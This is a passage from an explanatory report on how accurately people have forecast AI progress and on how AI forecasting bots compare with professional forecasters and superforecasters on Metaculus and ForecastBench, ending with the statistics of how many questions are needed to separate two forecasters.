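The average log score on the AI questions was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved continuous questions on the site. About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat distribution. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder or attracted less effort. The choice of question ranges could also explain the difference. If the scores use natural logarithms, ranges about 4.3 times as wide on the other questions, relative to the forecasters' uncertainty, would produce the gap of 1.47.

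Across all the questions, Prieto found no evidence of bias towards fast or slow progress, but forecasters erred in opposite directions on different kinds of question. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto doubts that all these quantities measure AI progress. For example, some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

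When forecasts were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, whereas a calibrated forecaster would have four times as many outcomes between the 10th and 50th as below the 10th. Accuracy wasn't noticeably worse on questions with longer horizons, and it didn't improve with the number of forecasters, which ranged from about 25 to 100.

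Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, also commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, starting in August 2021. The forecasting company Hypermind collected predictions of the best results in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022, the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH, and the result was 50.3%. Steinhardt then made his own predictions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, while Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. He acknowledged that two questions are too few to show that he was well calibrated.

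Steinhardt also made an early assessment of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose benchmark questions were about 2024. He used Metaculus' August 2023 forecasts, which drew on an extra year of information, as a stand-in for the outcomes. Metaculus gave the MMLU score a 50% chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance of exceeding the experts'. If Metaculus was right, both groups had been too confident that progress would be slow, and the superforecasters more so. The experts also did better against the eventual results.

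### AI systems against professional forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments, now called FutureEval, in which AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions. The questions cover many subjects and usually resolve within a few months. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 round. Metaculus combined the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another, and compared the two on 99 questions.

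The head-to-head score is the Peer score with two participants. On a yes-or-no question that resolves as yes, it is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
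| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the reported *p*-value of 0.935. The teams' scores were too close to tell apart in both 2026 rounds. The summer interval is compatible with a lead of about six points for either side, so the result doesn't establish that the teams are equally good.

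The spring results by question type suggest that bots may have caught up first on numbers.

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, since the spring round had only 27 numeric and nine multiple-choice questions. Numeric questions also gave bots some advantages unrelated to skill. Until Metaculus converts a whole-number question to its discrete format, bots can exploit narrow spikes of probability more easily than people, who have to shape their curves on a screen. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's range, so bots aren't penalised for their worst errors. The website doesn't let people submit such forecasts either.

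The professionals scored better than the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, the professionals would have had less than a 1% chance of winning that many. But the bots won many of their questions by larger margins, so the professionals had hardly any lead in average score. The average is the better measure, because a forecaster can win most questions by being slightly too confident and then lose heavily on the rest.

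Metaculus chose the bot team using questions that the professionals had not answered. This matters because the best of many entrants is usually lucky as well as skilful. The confidence intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide. Even if all 173 bots had been equally skilled, with independent luck, the leader would have finished nearly six points above the average.

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters only on yes-or-no questions. Half come from published data series, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In early 2026, Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend in ForecastBench scores and expected AI systems to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with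 superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. If the milestone is dated to July, the central forecast was about four months too late.

The evidence for parity was that the institute could not reject equal accuracy for several systems. The *p*-value was 0.41 for the best system, Cassi AI's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A small or noisy sample can produce such values even when accuracy differs. But Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgment.

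In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, mostly working alone and rarely updating, while the AI systems kept improving. The company also argues that some systems may largely copy market prices. An earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown. Cassi's system also checks its answers against market prices, which improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. At the time, the gap between the best AI systems and superforecasters was 0.017. Measuring what such a system adds would require using the market price as the baseline.

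Good Judgment also cited professionals' large leads in Metaculus' tournaments, but those leads had almost disappeared in the two 2026 rounds. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds, such as conditional forecasts. A question about an AI milestone ten years away is unlike most of the questions in either test. ForecastBench planned to add questions about percentiles in autumn 2026, which would test forecasts of quantities more directly.

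### How many questions are enough

The number of questions needed to separate two forecasters depends on the true average gap between their scores, *d*, and on how much the gap varies from question to question, measured by its standard deviation *s*. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the number of independent questions is about

7.85 × (*s*/*d*)².

Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of questions needed. The table applies the formula to A and B, to two rounds of FutureEval, and to a closely matched pair of forecasters.

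| Comparison | Average gap | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B on the log score, if A's probabilities are correct | 0.83 | 1.24 | 18 |
| Professionals and bots, second quarter of 2025 | 20 points | 42 points | about 34 |
| Professionals and bots, if the gap were 5 points | 5 points | 18 points | about 100 |
| Professionals and bots, spring 2026 | 1.25 points | 18 points | about 1,650 |
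| 65% (correct) and 60% on yes-or-no questions, log score | 0.0053 | 0.102 | about 2,900 |

The standard deviations for the FutureEval rounds follow from their published confidence intervals. If the true gap were the 1.25 points seen in spring 2026, Metaculus would need about 17 rounds of that round's size to detect it reliably. Separating forecasters A and B takes 17 questions with the RPS, almost the same number as with the log score. They are easy to separate because they disagree strongly about years 2 and 4.

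Correlation between questions makes the task harder. If the gaps on every pair of questions have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* questions provide as much information about the average gap as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 38 resolved questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament would be worth about eight. Four AI questions with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth 1.6. As *n* grows, the total approaches 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.1 even thousands of questions would be worth fewer than ten independent ones. That wouldn't be enough to separate A from B reliably.

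Metaculus gives less weight to questions whose outcomes it expects to be closely related. This prevents one event from dominating a ranking, but it doesn't add new information. In spring 2026, removing the weights left the same ten bots at the top and only swapped eighth and tenth place.

Evaluators can learn more about forecasters by choosing questions that depend on different causes. For AI, a set covering benchmark scores, revenue, chip production and regulation would be more informative than the same number of questions about benchmarks alone. Spreading the questions over time also helps, because forecasters who make new predictions each year can adjust for the last surprise, so that it counts against them only once.
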